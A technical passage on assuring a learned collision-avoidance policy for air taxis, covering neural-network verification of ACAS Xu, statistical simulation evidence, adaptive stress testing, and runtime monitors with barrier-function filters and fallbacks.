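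The intruder's behaviour can make a proof impossible. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second that may turn by up to 3 degrees per second could end up as far as 1.1 kilometres to either side of its original path after 30 seconds. The taxi would have to stay clear of the intruder wherever it went in that range. If the intruder is faster and deliberately chases the taxi, no policy can guarantee an escape. The applicant therefore has to state what the intruder may do, for example that it holds its course or turns at no more than 1 degree per second. That limit becomes part of the operational design domain, so the proof doesn't cover a helicopter that turns more sharply.

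Closed-loop results depend so much on such assumptions that Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a common benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. Other work tries to reduce the number of situations to check. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a simplified two-dimensional problem with a network trained by reinforcement learning. Their method looks for the critical situations in which the next command determines whether the aircraft will be safe later. According to *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (2022), checking the network in those situations is enough to guarantee safety in a large part of the range of situations. This could suit an air taxi, because most situations it meets leave plenty of time to correct a poor choice.

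### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

If a network copies a table, engineers can prove that it gives the same advice as the table and rely on the existing evidence for the table, instead of proving that the network avoids collisions. Damour and colleagues built a hybrid system on this idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021).

The range of inputs was divided into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, verifiers checked that the network could give only advisories that the table gives at one of the box's corners. A fast verifier that calculates bounds settled most boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact ones spent two to three days on the rest. The system keeps the table's entries for any box that fails or remains undecided. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in one of these boxes. If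 it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, so the system needed only a small part of the table. Damour and colleagues limited the work by fixing both aircraft speeds and considering only aircraft with no vertical separation left, but 304,000 boxes still remained.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* extends the idea to simplified horizontal and vertical systems. It checks the networks at all of the roughly 39 million points in the two tables and stores the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. The best network designs were right at 97% or more of the points. Together, the network and its stored corrections were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

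This check is simpler than Damour's, but it guarantees the advice only at the table's points, which for the horizontal system are about nine degrees apart in each angle. Aircraft are nearly always between these points, so the guarantee would hold in flight only if the system rounded its inputs to the nearest point. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones.

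The hybrid design is probably the strongest argument yet for certifying a neural network in collision avoidance, because storing more exceptions can make any network, however poor, match the table.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such table, and making one is impractical. The simplified version of the policy with four neighbours had 10¹⁷ cases, and storing five four-byte scores for each would take two million terabytes. If engineers could calculate and store the best manoeuvre for every case, they would also have little reason to train a policy.

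The applicant could compare the policy with ACAS Xu's table when only one other aircraft is near. But a disagreement wouldn't prove the policy wrong, because the policy can change speed and was trained with different penalties. Written rules are a better partial reference. Engineers could divide head-on encounters into boxes, prove that the policy turns right in most of them, and install a hand-written right turn for the rest. This would guarantee that the taxi turns right in every box, but not that the turn prevents a collision.

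### Proofs about several aircraft

A rule that is correct for one intruder may be wrong for two. For example, an air taxi should turn right to avoid a head-on intruder unless another is close on its right. Engineers would have to write every such exception into the property before a verifier could check it, and the number of exceptions grows with each additional intruder.

One way round this is to assess each intruder separately and combine the scores, as Julian and colleagues did. They simulated ten aircraft that all used the networks, and none came within 5,564 feet of another, but this was a single example. Proofs about each pair don't carry over to the combination, as these invented costs show (the lowest is best):

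| | Turn left | Fly straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder A | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Intruder B | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 13 |

A verifier could prove that the network always turns to avoid A when A is alone, and always turns to avoid B when B is alone. When both are present, the aircraft flies straight on. Neither proof shows whether flying straight is the best compromise or will cause a collision.

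The alternative is to analyse all the aircraft together, which quickly becomes impractical. Bak and Tran's coarsest analysis of two aircraft had 1.27 million starting cases. With the same rounding, a third aircraft could have any of about 46,000 positions, 240 headings and 12 speeds, which multiplies the number of cases by more than 130 million. At the pace of their 32-minute proof, the same 128-processor server would need about 2,800 years. This estimate is rough, because symmetry would reduce the number of cases but each one would take longer to check.

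Researchers are working on methods that avoid this growth. Since 2026, the standard format for verification problems has been able to describe several networks in one property. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) verifies several networks that have memory and act in an uncertain environment. Most earlier methods could handle only one network or a limited time span. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each vehicle its own safety certificate, based partly on barrier functions. Each certificate depends only on nearby vehicles, and engineers can reuse it for another group with the same structure.

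That last approach suits a fleet of identical taxis best, because one certificate might serve many of them. So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested it on groups of robots and lines of road vehicles, and they still call formal guarantees for large systems "a fundamental challenge". A robot can usually stop if its neighbours leave it no safe path, which is harder for a winged taxi in cruise. The certificate would also have to account for aircraft that don't use the policy.

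An encounter between two taxis is easier to verify. If both use the same policy and have accurate data, the verifier can determine the intruder's behaviour exactly by running the network for each aircraft, instead of allowing for every possible turn. The same method would work for taxis from two manufacturers if the verifier had both sets of weights.

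## Gathering statistical evidence from simulation

When a proof is infeasible, the applicant can test the policy in a large sample of simulated encounters and estimate how often it fails. Authorities have relied on this kind of evidence for airliners' collision-avoidance systems since the early 1980s. Engineers draw the test encounters from an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft meet, and the estimated failure rate depends heavily on that model.

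### How engineers build an encounter model

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested the current version of TCAS II with a model of US traffic. The model was based on nine months of radar recordings, covering about 24 million flight hours. A filter picked out 393,077 encounters in which two aircraft came close enough for TCAS to act, or one for every 61 flight hours.

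Engineers then fit probabilities to the recorded heights, speeds, turns and climb rates. They can't treat these variables as independent because, for example, aircraft tend to fly faster at greater heights. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that encounter models often use two Bayesian networks, which record how each variable depends on the others. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates each aircraft's turns, climbs and speed changes over time. A computer can then use the networks to produce millions of artificial encounters that resemble those recorded by radar.

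If air traffic control is involved, its instructions link the two flight paths, so a "correlated" model generates them together. For aircraft that fly under visual rules without a controller, an "uncorrelated" model generates each path separately and then combines them. Data now also come from sources other than radar. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) uses aircraft position broadcasts recorded by a community network of ground receivers.

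The filter matters for a learned policy because it selects encounters in which TCAS would probably act, while the taxi policy may manoeuvre a minute earlier, or when TCAS would do nothing. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) cautions that encounters meant to trigger collision avoidance may not suit a system that keeps aircraft well clear. The applicant would need a separate set of encounters for each function.

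### Unresolved and induced NMACs

Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the avoidance system. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) that happens in both runs is unresolved, and one that happens only with the system is induced. Dividing each count by the number of NMACs without the system gives two ratios that add up to the risk ratio.

Espindle and colleagues ran 500,000 encounters. Without TCAS, the probability of an NMAC was about 0.3% per encounter.

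| Both aircraft have TCAS | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One crew ignores its advisories | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

When one crew ignores its advisories, unresolved NMACs become about four times as common and induced NMACs about 14 times as common. TCAS then causes almost half of the remaining NMACs. Counting unresolved and induced NMACs separately for a learned policy would show whether it mostly fails to act or mostly acts when it shouldn't.

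### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the policy flies n independent encounters that would each have ended in an NMAC, and resolves them all. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so engineers can state with 95% confidence that:

p ≤ 3 ÷ n

The table applies this rule to the risk ratios that the collision targets may require. The third column assumes that 0.3% of encounters are potential NMACs, as in the US model. The last two columns use the invented fleet's rate of one potential NMAC per 10,000 flight hours.

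| Risk ratio to show | Potential NMACs, all resolved | Encounters drawn at random | Flight hours to meet that many | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 100,000 | 3 million | 15 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1 million | 30 million | 150 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10 million | 300 million | 1,500 |

A policy that only just meets its target would probably fail this test. With a true risk ratio of 10⁻⁴, it would average three NMACs in 30,000 encounters and have only a 5% chance of none. Even a policy ten times better would have at least one NMAC about a quarter of the time. A test plan that allows one NMAC needs about 47,000 encounters, and the applicant should agree on that plan with the authority before running the test.

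Engineers can find only unresolved failures by simulating the 30,000 potential NMACs. To find induced ones, they also have to simulate the harmless encounters, which make up nearly all of the 10 million. The computing is manageable, since a thousand processors would finish in less than three hours at one second per encounter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) lists sets of 6 million and 75 million encounters used to compare ACAS X with TCAS.

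Meeting the target will be harder than running the test. Even when both crews respond, TCAS has a risk ratio about 160 times the 10⁻⁴ that the strictest collision target requires of the taxi policy. That is acceptable for airliners because controllers and crews prevent most conflicts before TCAS is needed.

Flying cannot replace simulation. To show fewer than 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, the applicant would need 3 billion collision-free hours, which would take the hypothetical fleet 15,000 years. All the world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year, so even they would need 40 years.

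### Importance sampling

Most encounters drawn at random are harmless. Importance sampling includes more of the dangerous ones, then gives them less weight to correct the estimate:

NMAC probability ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ f(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if encounter x ends in an NMAC and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the encounter's probability in the traffic model, and q(x) is its probability in the test sample.

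Espindle and colleagues sampled encounters so that 95% had a planned horizontal miss distance below 500 feet and 47.5% had a planned vertical miss distance below 100 feet. About 45% of the sample therefore began as potential NMACs, compared with 0.3% under the traffic model, so each potential NMAC received roughly 1/150 of the weight of an ordinary encounter. The 500,000 weighted encounters gave the same estimate of NMAC probability without TCAS as a million unweighted ones, and the estimate converged much sooner.

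They chose these proportions after a trial run in which most of the NMACs with TCAS came from encounters that were already close. A learned policy may fail in other kinds of encounter. With the same proportions, only about 25 of the 500,000 encounters would have a planned miss distance of more than 500 feet horizontally and 900 feet vertically, and those are the encounters in which a needless manoeuvre could turn a safe pass into an NMAC.

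A few rare failures can also dominate the estimate. Suppose 10,000 weighted encounters include four NMACs, each with a weight of 1/150 (invented figures). The estimated probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. One more NMAC, in a type of encounter with a weight of 20, would raise it to 0.002, about 750 times as high. If the sample missed that type, the engineers would get the low estimate with no sign that it was wrong. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) likewise cautions that probabilities may be misleading when engineers speed up the search for rare failures. The applicant should therefore base the sampling on trial runs of the learned policy itself and add a large unweighted sample of ordinary traffic.

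### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without estimating how often they occur. A search program controls the random events in the simulation, such as when each pilot turns or climbs. It loses points for choosing improbable events and for letting the aircraft miss each other by a wide margin, and it may gain points for a near midair collision (NMAC). It uses reinforcement learning to look for the most probable way to make the system fail.

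*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports searches for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulations of a prototype of ACAS X. The searches found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting situations were already dangerous and many of the NMACs required very unusual flying. In some, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it.

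One simulated failure with three aircraft is relevant to air taxis. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft can receive contradictory messages from two others. When this happens, it normally stays level while the other two climb or descend around it. In this encounter, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but tests with only two aircraft per encounter could not have revealed it.

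A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the other 82 situations with two aircraft, either no NMAC was possible or the program missed it. Engineers can't apply the 3 ÷ n rule, because the program does not draw encounters at random. An applicant could make such a result more convincing by planting known flaws in copies of the policy and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 19 out of 20 but none in the real policy, that is reasonable evidence that the real policy has no similar flaws, though it is not evidence about other kinds of flaws.

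The method is also useful for checking a retrained policy, because the program can run two systems side by side and look for encounters that only one of them resolves. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 NMACs that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X. An applicant could compare the old and new weights in the same way to look for failures that retraining introduced.

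### Why the evidence is weaker for a shared learned policy

Dense air taxi traffic does not exist yet, so there are no recordings of it. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) instead builds a traffic model from an expert's judgment. A program repeatedly showed the expert two sets of simulated landings, asked which looked more realistic, and used the answers to adjust its penalties for acceleration, jerky motion and speed near the ground. This produced realistic-looking landings in a few minutes, but an expert can't know how 60 taxis will behave around one city. The model also generates each taxi's path independently of other aircraft.

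Results can vary greatly between models, even with plenty of data. On the US model, TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 12.29% against an aircraft without TCAS. An earlier study on a European model gave 22.1% for a nearly identical version. One reason is that aircraft in the European model climb and descend more, which makes their height harder for TCAS to track. If an authority applied ICAO's 18% limit to both figures, only the US result would meet it.

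For the taxi, errors in the model could matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose the policy resolves all 30,000 potential NMACs in simulation, but one real conflict in 1,000 is of a kind the model never generates, and the policy fails in half of those (these figures are invented). The real risk ratio is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit the test appeared to establish.

The US model also generates only two aircraft at a time, so it misses secondary conflicts. Espindle and colleagues replayed radar recordings from around Boston to check how new TCAS advisories affect third aircraft, but could reproduce only about a quarter of them. If the taxi applicant simulates the whole airspace instead, encounters in one simulated evening are not independent, because a single storm may cause ten of them. Engineers should therefore count each evening as one trial, and 30,000 potential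 NMACs may provide far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

A policy that adjusts speeds throughout a flight also affects which encounters occur, whereas TCAS intervenes so rarely that engineers can treat airliner encounters as given. In simulations by Sharifi and colleagues, the number of NMACs also depended on the other fleet's policy.

The risk ratio can be misleading when the policy itself creates conflicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that traffic produces 1,000 potential near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and the policy fails to resolve ten, a ratio of 0.01. A retrained version creates another 1,000 conflicts, all easy to resolve, and resolves every one. If engineers build the encounter set from the new traffic, the ratio falls to 0.005, although the number of NMACs is unchanged. The applicant should therefore also report NMACs per flight hour.

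### Errors that the training simulator hides

A policy can adapt to errors in its simulator, and tests in the same simulator will not reveal those errors. Stroeve's study of ACAS X, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, suggests how this might happen. Engineers have usually simulated encounters with perfect altimeters and added a random error to the vertical miss distance afterwards. Stroeve instead included the error in the simulation, where it could change the advisories. In one encounter, ACAS Xa achieved a vertical miss distance of 1,376 feet with perfect sensors, but a run with sensor errors ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

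In encounters with horizontal turns, this more realistic method raised the estimated NMAC probability by 63% for ACAS Xa and 5.6% for TCAS II. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have made ACAS Xa less robust by tuning it in simulations that used the simpler method. These increases don't show that ACAS Xa is less safe than TCAS II, because its NMAC probability was low to begin with and Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they occur. But overfitting to the simulator could be worse with reinforcement learning, which can exploit any regularity in the simulation. For example, if simulated intruders never turn faster than 3 degrees per second, the policy may learn to pass just outside the area they can reach at that rate.

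Short simulations can hide other problems. Stroeve simulated drone encounters from five minutes before closest approach to five minutes after it. When two drones at the same speed converged at 45 degrees, the one following ACAS Xu's guidance turned back and forth but never got past the other, which might have counted as a success in a one-minute test.

### Independent simulators, real traffic and gradual growth

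Stroeve recommends that authorities base approval on methods sufficiently independent of those used in design. For the taxi policy, a separate team could write a second simulator, with its own models of the aircraft, sensor errors and traffic, and not use it for training. A policy that exploited errors in the first simulator would probably perform worse in the second. The applicant could also test the policy on established encounter sets. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes sets that engineers generally accept for measuring collision-avoidance performance, including one with a hovering aircraft. Two teams may still make the same wrong guess about future taxi traffic, so agreement between their simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real flights.

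Flight tests can check part of each simulator. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct both the system and its simulation tools. Even if all 279 had been potential NMACs, they could not have shown a risk ratio below about 1%. But they were enough to compare predicted and actual flight paths. An applicant could do the same with the taxi by recording the simulator's prediction before each flight.

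Running the policy in shadow mode on piloted taxis, where its outputs don't affect the flight, would supply real traffic data for the encounter model. At the US rate of one encounter per 61 flight hours, the hypothetical fleet would record about 3,300 encounters a year, less than 1% of the number used to build the US model, though it should record more in dense traffic.

For piloted taxis, real operations would also show how crews respond to advice. TCAS used to tell pilots to "adjust vertical speed", but monitoring between 2001 and 2005 found that an unexpectedly high number of pilots adjusted it in the wrong direction. Version 7.1 tells them to "level off" instead. A simulation in which the simulated pilots always respond correctly could not have revealed this confusion.

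Once the policy controls taxis, the operator can increase traffic in stages. It might begin with 15 taxis and add more only if the simulator's predictions have been correct so far. The earlier example assumed that 60 taxis lose well clear once per 500 flight hours. If all those conflicts are between taxis and their rate is proportional to the number of taxis, 15 taxis would lose well clear once per 2,000 flight hours, or 25 times a year. If they did so 45 times in a year, that would be strong evidence that the simulator was wrong, and the operator should not add taxis until engineers have found out why.

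The early stages can't fully test the later ones. Fifteen taxis would have about one potential NMAC a year, compared with 20 for the full fleet. Five of the fifteen taxis would seldom be close together, and long chains of conflicts might appear only above a certain density. The operator should add fewer taxis at a time as the fleet grows. The authority should write the conditions for each increase into the approval, because an operator that has paid for the next ten taxis will be reluctant to leave them on the ground.

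## Adding a runtime monitor and a fallback

Even after proof and simulation, an air taxi can face an encounter that nobody checked. Runtime assurance guards against this in flight. When the learned policy proposes a manoeuvre, a simpler program called the monitor predicts whether the taxi would stay safe, and a fallback takes over if it would not. The applicant has to certify the monitor and the fallback to the full standard, but may then be able to provide less evidence about the learned policy.

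### How ASTM F3269 divides the work

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, describes this architecture. It applies to any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through accepted aviation development processes, and surrounds it with four parts that have:

- The input manager checks the sensor data for impossible values and for readings that contradict each other.
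- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the function's output or both with set limits.
- The switch connects either the complex function or a fallback to the controls, never both.
- The recovery function is the fallback.

US Air Force F-16s already carry a system of this kind, with the pilot as the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes control from the pilot, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then hands control back. Terrain is easier to avoid than traffic, though, because it is mapped and doesn't move.

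The monitor uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the predefined bounds, and if it does, the runtime assurance has failed. The trigger threshold comes earlier, to leave time for the fallback to work. As an invented example, suppose the sensors take 1 second to report, the monitor takes half a second to decide, and the fallback takes 1 second to start its manoeuvre and 15 to finish it. Two air taxis closing at 120 metres per second would get 2.1 kilometres closer in those 17.5 seconds, so the threshold must be at least that far from the bounds.

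The architecture protects the aircraft only where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can resolve it:

coverage = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some fallback covers)

If the only fallback is a climb, for example, a taxi that has lost thrust can't use it. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, explains that the applicant must close each gap in coverage with a new monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation in that condition. A prohibition is hard to enforce when other aircraft create the condition, as when an operator forbids flights with five aircraft close together but the fifth belongs to another company.

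### Lowering the assurance level of the learned part

The monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the avoidance function requires, which is level A for the pilotless taxi. Nagarajan and colleagues confirm that this requirement applies to any level A function. Level A is achievable because these parts can be small, conventional programs with traceable requirements.

ARP4754 limits how far the policy's own level can fall. The limit depends on the functions that would all have to go wrong to cause a failure condition, in this case the policy and its monitor. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (FAA Software & AEH Conference, 2008) calls these functions a functional failure set and counts systematic errors as well as random failures. For a catastrophic condition, ARP4754 lets the applicant either assign level A to one member and lower levels to the others, based on their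 individual effects but no lower than C, or assign level B to two members.

The first option lowers the policy to level C, which still calls for the low-level requirements that a trained network lacks. The second doesn't help, because the policy can't meet level B. ARP4754 alone therefore gives applicants less relief than they might hope.

F3269 goes further by allowing a complex function with no conventional assurance evidence. But ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft and says only that it may suit some aspects of crewed ones, so an authority would have to agree to its use on a passenger taxi. To justify a level below C, the applicant would in effect have to show that the taxi stays safe whatever the policy outputs. Evidence about the network could still help, since Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an applicant takes partial credit for assurance already done on the complex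 function.

To use the lower level under ARP4754, the applicant needs two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the policy and the monitor work from different requirements, so one mistaken requirement can't affect both. Item development independence means that their designs and code come from separate development work, so the same mistake is unlikely in both. The applicant also needs isolation, a term from *AC 25.1309-1A*, an older FAA circular, which means that the failure of one element does not cause the failure of another. For example, the monitor must keep running if the policy freezes.

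Even with separate teams and computers, the two parts can fail together if they share an assumption, such as how fast other aircraft can turn, or rely on the same false broadcast position.

### A barrier function for two taxis

A control barrier function is one way to build the monitor. It assigns a number, h, to each situation, and the safe set contains every situation in which h is zero or more. The monitor allows only commands that keep h at zero or above.

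The earlier example of two taxis on one route shows how this works. The leader slows from 60 to 45 metres per second for a minute, and the follower is 1,500 metres behind at 60. Let d be the gap in metres, c the closing speed in metres per second, and a the follower's acceleration. With invented settings, the barrier is:

h = d − 500 − 20c

The follower must therefore keep 500 metres plus 20 seconds' worth of closing. While the leader holds its speed, the gap shrinks at rate c, and c changes at rate a, so:

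rate of change of h = −c − 20a

The filter requires this rate to be at least −0.05h. The barrier value may fall quickly when the margin is large, but it can't fall at all once it reaches zero. Rearranging gives the limit on the command:

a ≤ (0.05h − c) ÷ 20

If the policy's command is within the limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest acceleration that is allowed.

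| Gap (metres) | Closing speed (m/s) | h | Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) | Policy's command (m/s²) | Flown (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 | 700 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 15 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 200 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 200 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 800 | 15 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1,100 | 30 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | No safe command |

If the policy keeps commanding a steady speed, the filter does nothing for 27 seconds, until the gap is 1,100 metres. It then slows the taxi gently, at no more than 0.28 m/s². When the leader speeds up after a minute, the gap is about 710 metres, compared with 600 metres without the filter.

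The last row requires the aircraft to slow by at least 1.5 m/s², but *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an air taxi can slow by no more than 1 m/s². The engineers would have to exclude closing speeds above 20 m/s from this safe set, or make the filter act earlier at higher speeds.

The guarantee also assumes that the leader holds its speed. If the leader might brake at 1 m/s² at any moment, every limit in the table falls by 1 m/s², and the filter would be about to intervene at 1,500 metres. Protecting against worse behaviour by other aircraft always requires more distance.

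Slowing down can't resolve a head-on encounter, so a complete barrier must include turns. Choi and colleagues calculated their barrier numerically over the two aircraft's relative position, relative heading and speeds. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor and was done before any simulated flight.

A barrier filter adjusts the command, whereas the switch in F3269 hands control to a separate fallback. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the second edition of F3269 "opens the door" to filters. An applicant would still need a separate fallback for when the filter finds no safe command.

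### Choosing a fallback

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) includes the standard's 2017 wording, which distinguishes temporary fallbacks from terminal ones. An ACAS Xr advisory or a geometric rule such as "turn right" would be temporary because it hands control back, whereas landing would be terminal because it keeps control until the flight ends. Each fallback depends on assumptions that the monitor has to check before switching to it.

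| Fallback | Battery reserve | Hover | Free airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xr advisory | Enough for a climb or turn and the return to course | Not needed, but its advisories work less well near hover | Room in the advised direction, including above the ground and buildings |
| Geometric rule | Enough for a short detour | Not needed | Room on the side that the rule prescribes |
| Slow down and land | Enough for the diversion, any queue and the landing | Needed at the end, and during any wait in hover | A clear path and an empty landing site |

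ACAS Xr would be the best of the three at avoiding collisions, once it is approved. A geometric rule is easy to develop to level A but considers only one intruder.

Slowing down and landing takes too long to be useful in the last half-minute before a possible collision. At 1 m/s², a taxi flying at 60 m/s needs a minute and 1,800 metres to stop. Choi and colleagues also set a minimum speed of 30 m/s for wing-borne flight, below which the rotors would have to take over the lift. This fallback better suits a taxi that has left its operational design domain but is not yet in conflict with another aircraft. The operator would need to reserve energy for it on every flight, in addition to the energy used for ordinary avoidance.

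The fallback may be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes designs in which an unassured backup controller proposes an escape path and a monitor checks it. If the controller fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check. This works well around fixed obstacles, but in traffic the stored path may be out of date within seconds.

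### Correcting the manoeuvre or the inputs

The barrier example used exact positions, but Zongo and Wei tested the effect of satellite navigation errors. They used the same delivery-drone scenario and 60-metre limit on position errors as Zongo and colleagues' training study, with about 65 drones per episode and speed errors of up to 2 metres per second. The errors made nearby traffic look safer than it was. An NMAC again meant a pass within 100 metres.

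They compared two filters that both start by finding the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the received data. The action filter uses a barrier function to check the policy's chosen action against that picture and, if the action fails, substitutes the nearest one that passes. The observation filter gives the picture to the policy, and the aircraft flies whatever action the policy chooses.

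The observation filter reduced NMACs from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all levels of degradation. The action filter made no measurable difference. Even at its most cautious setting, where it overrode almost every decision when the data were nearly accurate, it did not improve safety. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the barrier checks one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, so overriding one step can spoil the sequence.

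The more effective filter would be harder to certify. An authority can check the action filter's formal condition without trusting the policy. But NMACs continued even though an action that met the condition almost always existed, perhaps because the prediction assumed that other drones would hold their speed. The observation filter worked far better, but it depends on the policy to respond correctly, so the applicant would have to assure the policy.

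When navigation data were accurate, NMACs rose from two to eight in 100 episodes with the observation filter on. Those counts are small, but if the rates are right and all levels of degradation are equally likely, leaving the filter on all the time does more harm than good when navigation is accurate more than about 80% of the time. A better design would probably turn the filter on only when the receiver reports poor signals, although a skilled attacker might avoid triggering that report.

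### When several neighbours set conflicting limits

Using a separate barrier for each pair of aircraft can fail when three meet. Suppose the barrier for one neighbour requires an air taxi to turn right by at least 2 degrees per second, and the barrier for another requires it to turn left by at least 1 (invented figures). The taxi can meet either requirement, but not both. Researchers call the region where this happens a "leaky corner". In an example by Choi and colleagues, three air taxis start in positions that are safe for every pair, but still come too close even though all three try to avoid each other.

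Because analysing all the aircraft together is impractical, Choi and colleagues combined three layers:

1. The learned policy tries to keep the taxi out of such situations. In training, it receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are within a "potential conflict range" and getting closer. That range is 4,600 feet if the required separation is 2,200 feet.
2. A selection program picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value.
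3. A barrier filter adjusts the manoeuvre for that neighbour only.

The filter was off for the first half of training. After that, the required separation increased gradually, because strict filtering from the start tends to produce an overcautious policy.

They simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area with a required separation of 1,500 feet, which is also the terminal-area definition of well clear. Eight taxis merged into a single corridor in one scenario, and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the other. The table gives averages over 25 episodes for three training methods.

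| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 seconds | 0.055% | 987 seconds | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 seconds | 0.042% | 781 seconds | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 seconds | 0.021% | 661 seconds | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. It also more than halved the share of records in which taxis were too close while merging, but barely changed that share at the crossing. Training with the filter alone doubled the share at the crossing, possibly because the policy came to depend on a filter that handles one neighbour at a time. In a test with three small real drones, the full method completed a course in 13 seconds, compared with 25 for a policy trained without the filter.

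The simulations were two-dimensional, so the taxis could not climb or descend to avoid a collision. The formal guarantee covers only pairs of taxis. Keeping all but one neighbour outside the conflict range prevents a taxi from facing conflicting limits, but doesn't show that its neighbours can avoid each other at the same time.

Even that condition would be hard to meet over a city. Suppose, in an invented example, that 34 taxis are at random positions at the same height over an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. Each would have two or more neighbours within 4,600 feet about 9% of the time, or about 28% of the time with 68 taxis. Using several heights would reduce these percentages, but crowding around landing sites would raise them.

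### Does the learned policy still need assurance?

Critics of runtime assurance can argue that the learned policy contributes only efficiency if the monitor guarantees safety, and that if the monitor can't do so in dense traffic, the policy has to prevent some of the collisions, so the applicant must still assure the policy.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on the probability of a violation that is the same for every policy, including one that deliberately tries to cause a collision. The proof requires the monitor to produce a set of allowed actions before each decision. The aircraft must fly an action from that set or use the fallback, which must have its own safety case. An applicant who met these conditions could retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument, which would remove one of the largest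 costs of a learned system.

These conditions are hard to meet, however. The limit applies to the monitor's total risk across all decisions. At one decision per second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour leaves less than 3 × 10⁻¹³ for each decision. The monitor must also evaluate the whole set of allowed actions together. If it instead tests proposals one at a time and wrongly accepts each unsafe one with 5% probability, and the policy proposes ten unsafe manoeuvres in turn, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 40%, assuming independent errors.

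Poor sensors also limit what a monitor can do. If two traffic situations need different manoeuvres but produce nearly the same readings, no monitor can be both reliable and permissive. Under Wan and colleagues' theorem, if the readings overlap by 90% and the monitor may be wrong only 1% of the time, it can allow a useful action in at most 11% of cases. In the other cases, the air taxi would be on its fallback and lose the policy's efficiency. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on road vehicles, likewise calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck.

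Choi and colleagues' design illustrates the second half of the dilemma. Its first layer, the learned policy, is meant to keep taxis out of situations that the filter can't resolve. That is a safety function, so an authority would have good reason to ask for evidence about it.

Supporters can reply that fewer interventions also make the taxi safer, because no fallback is perfect:

collision rate = interventions per flight hour × probability that an intervention fails

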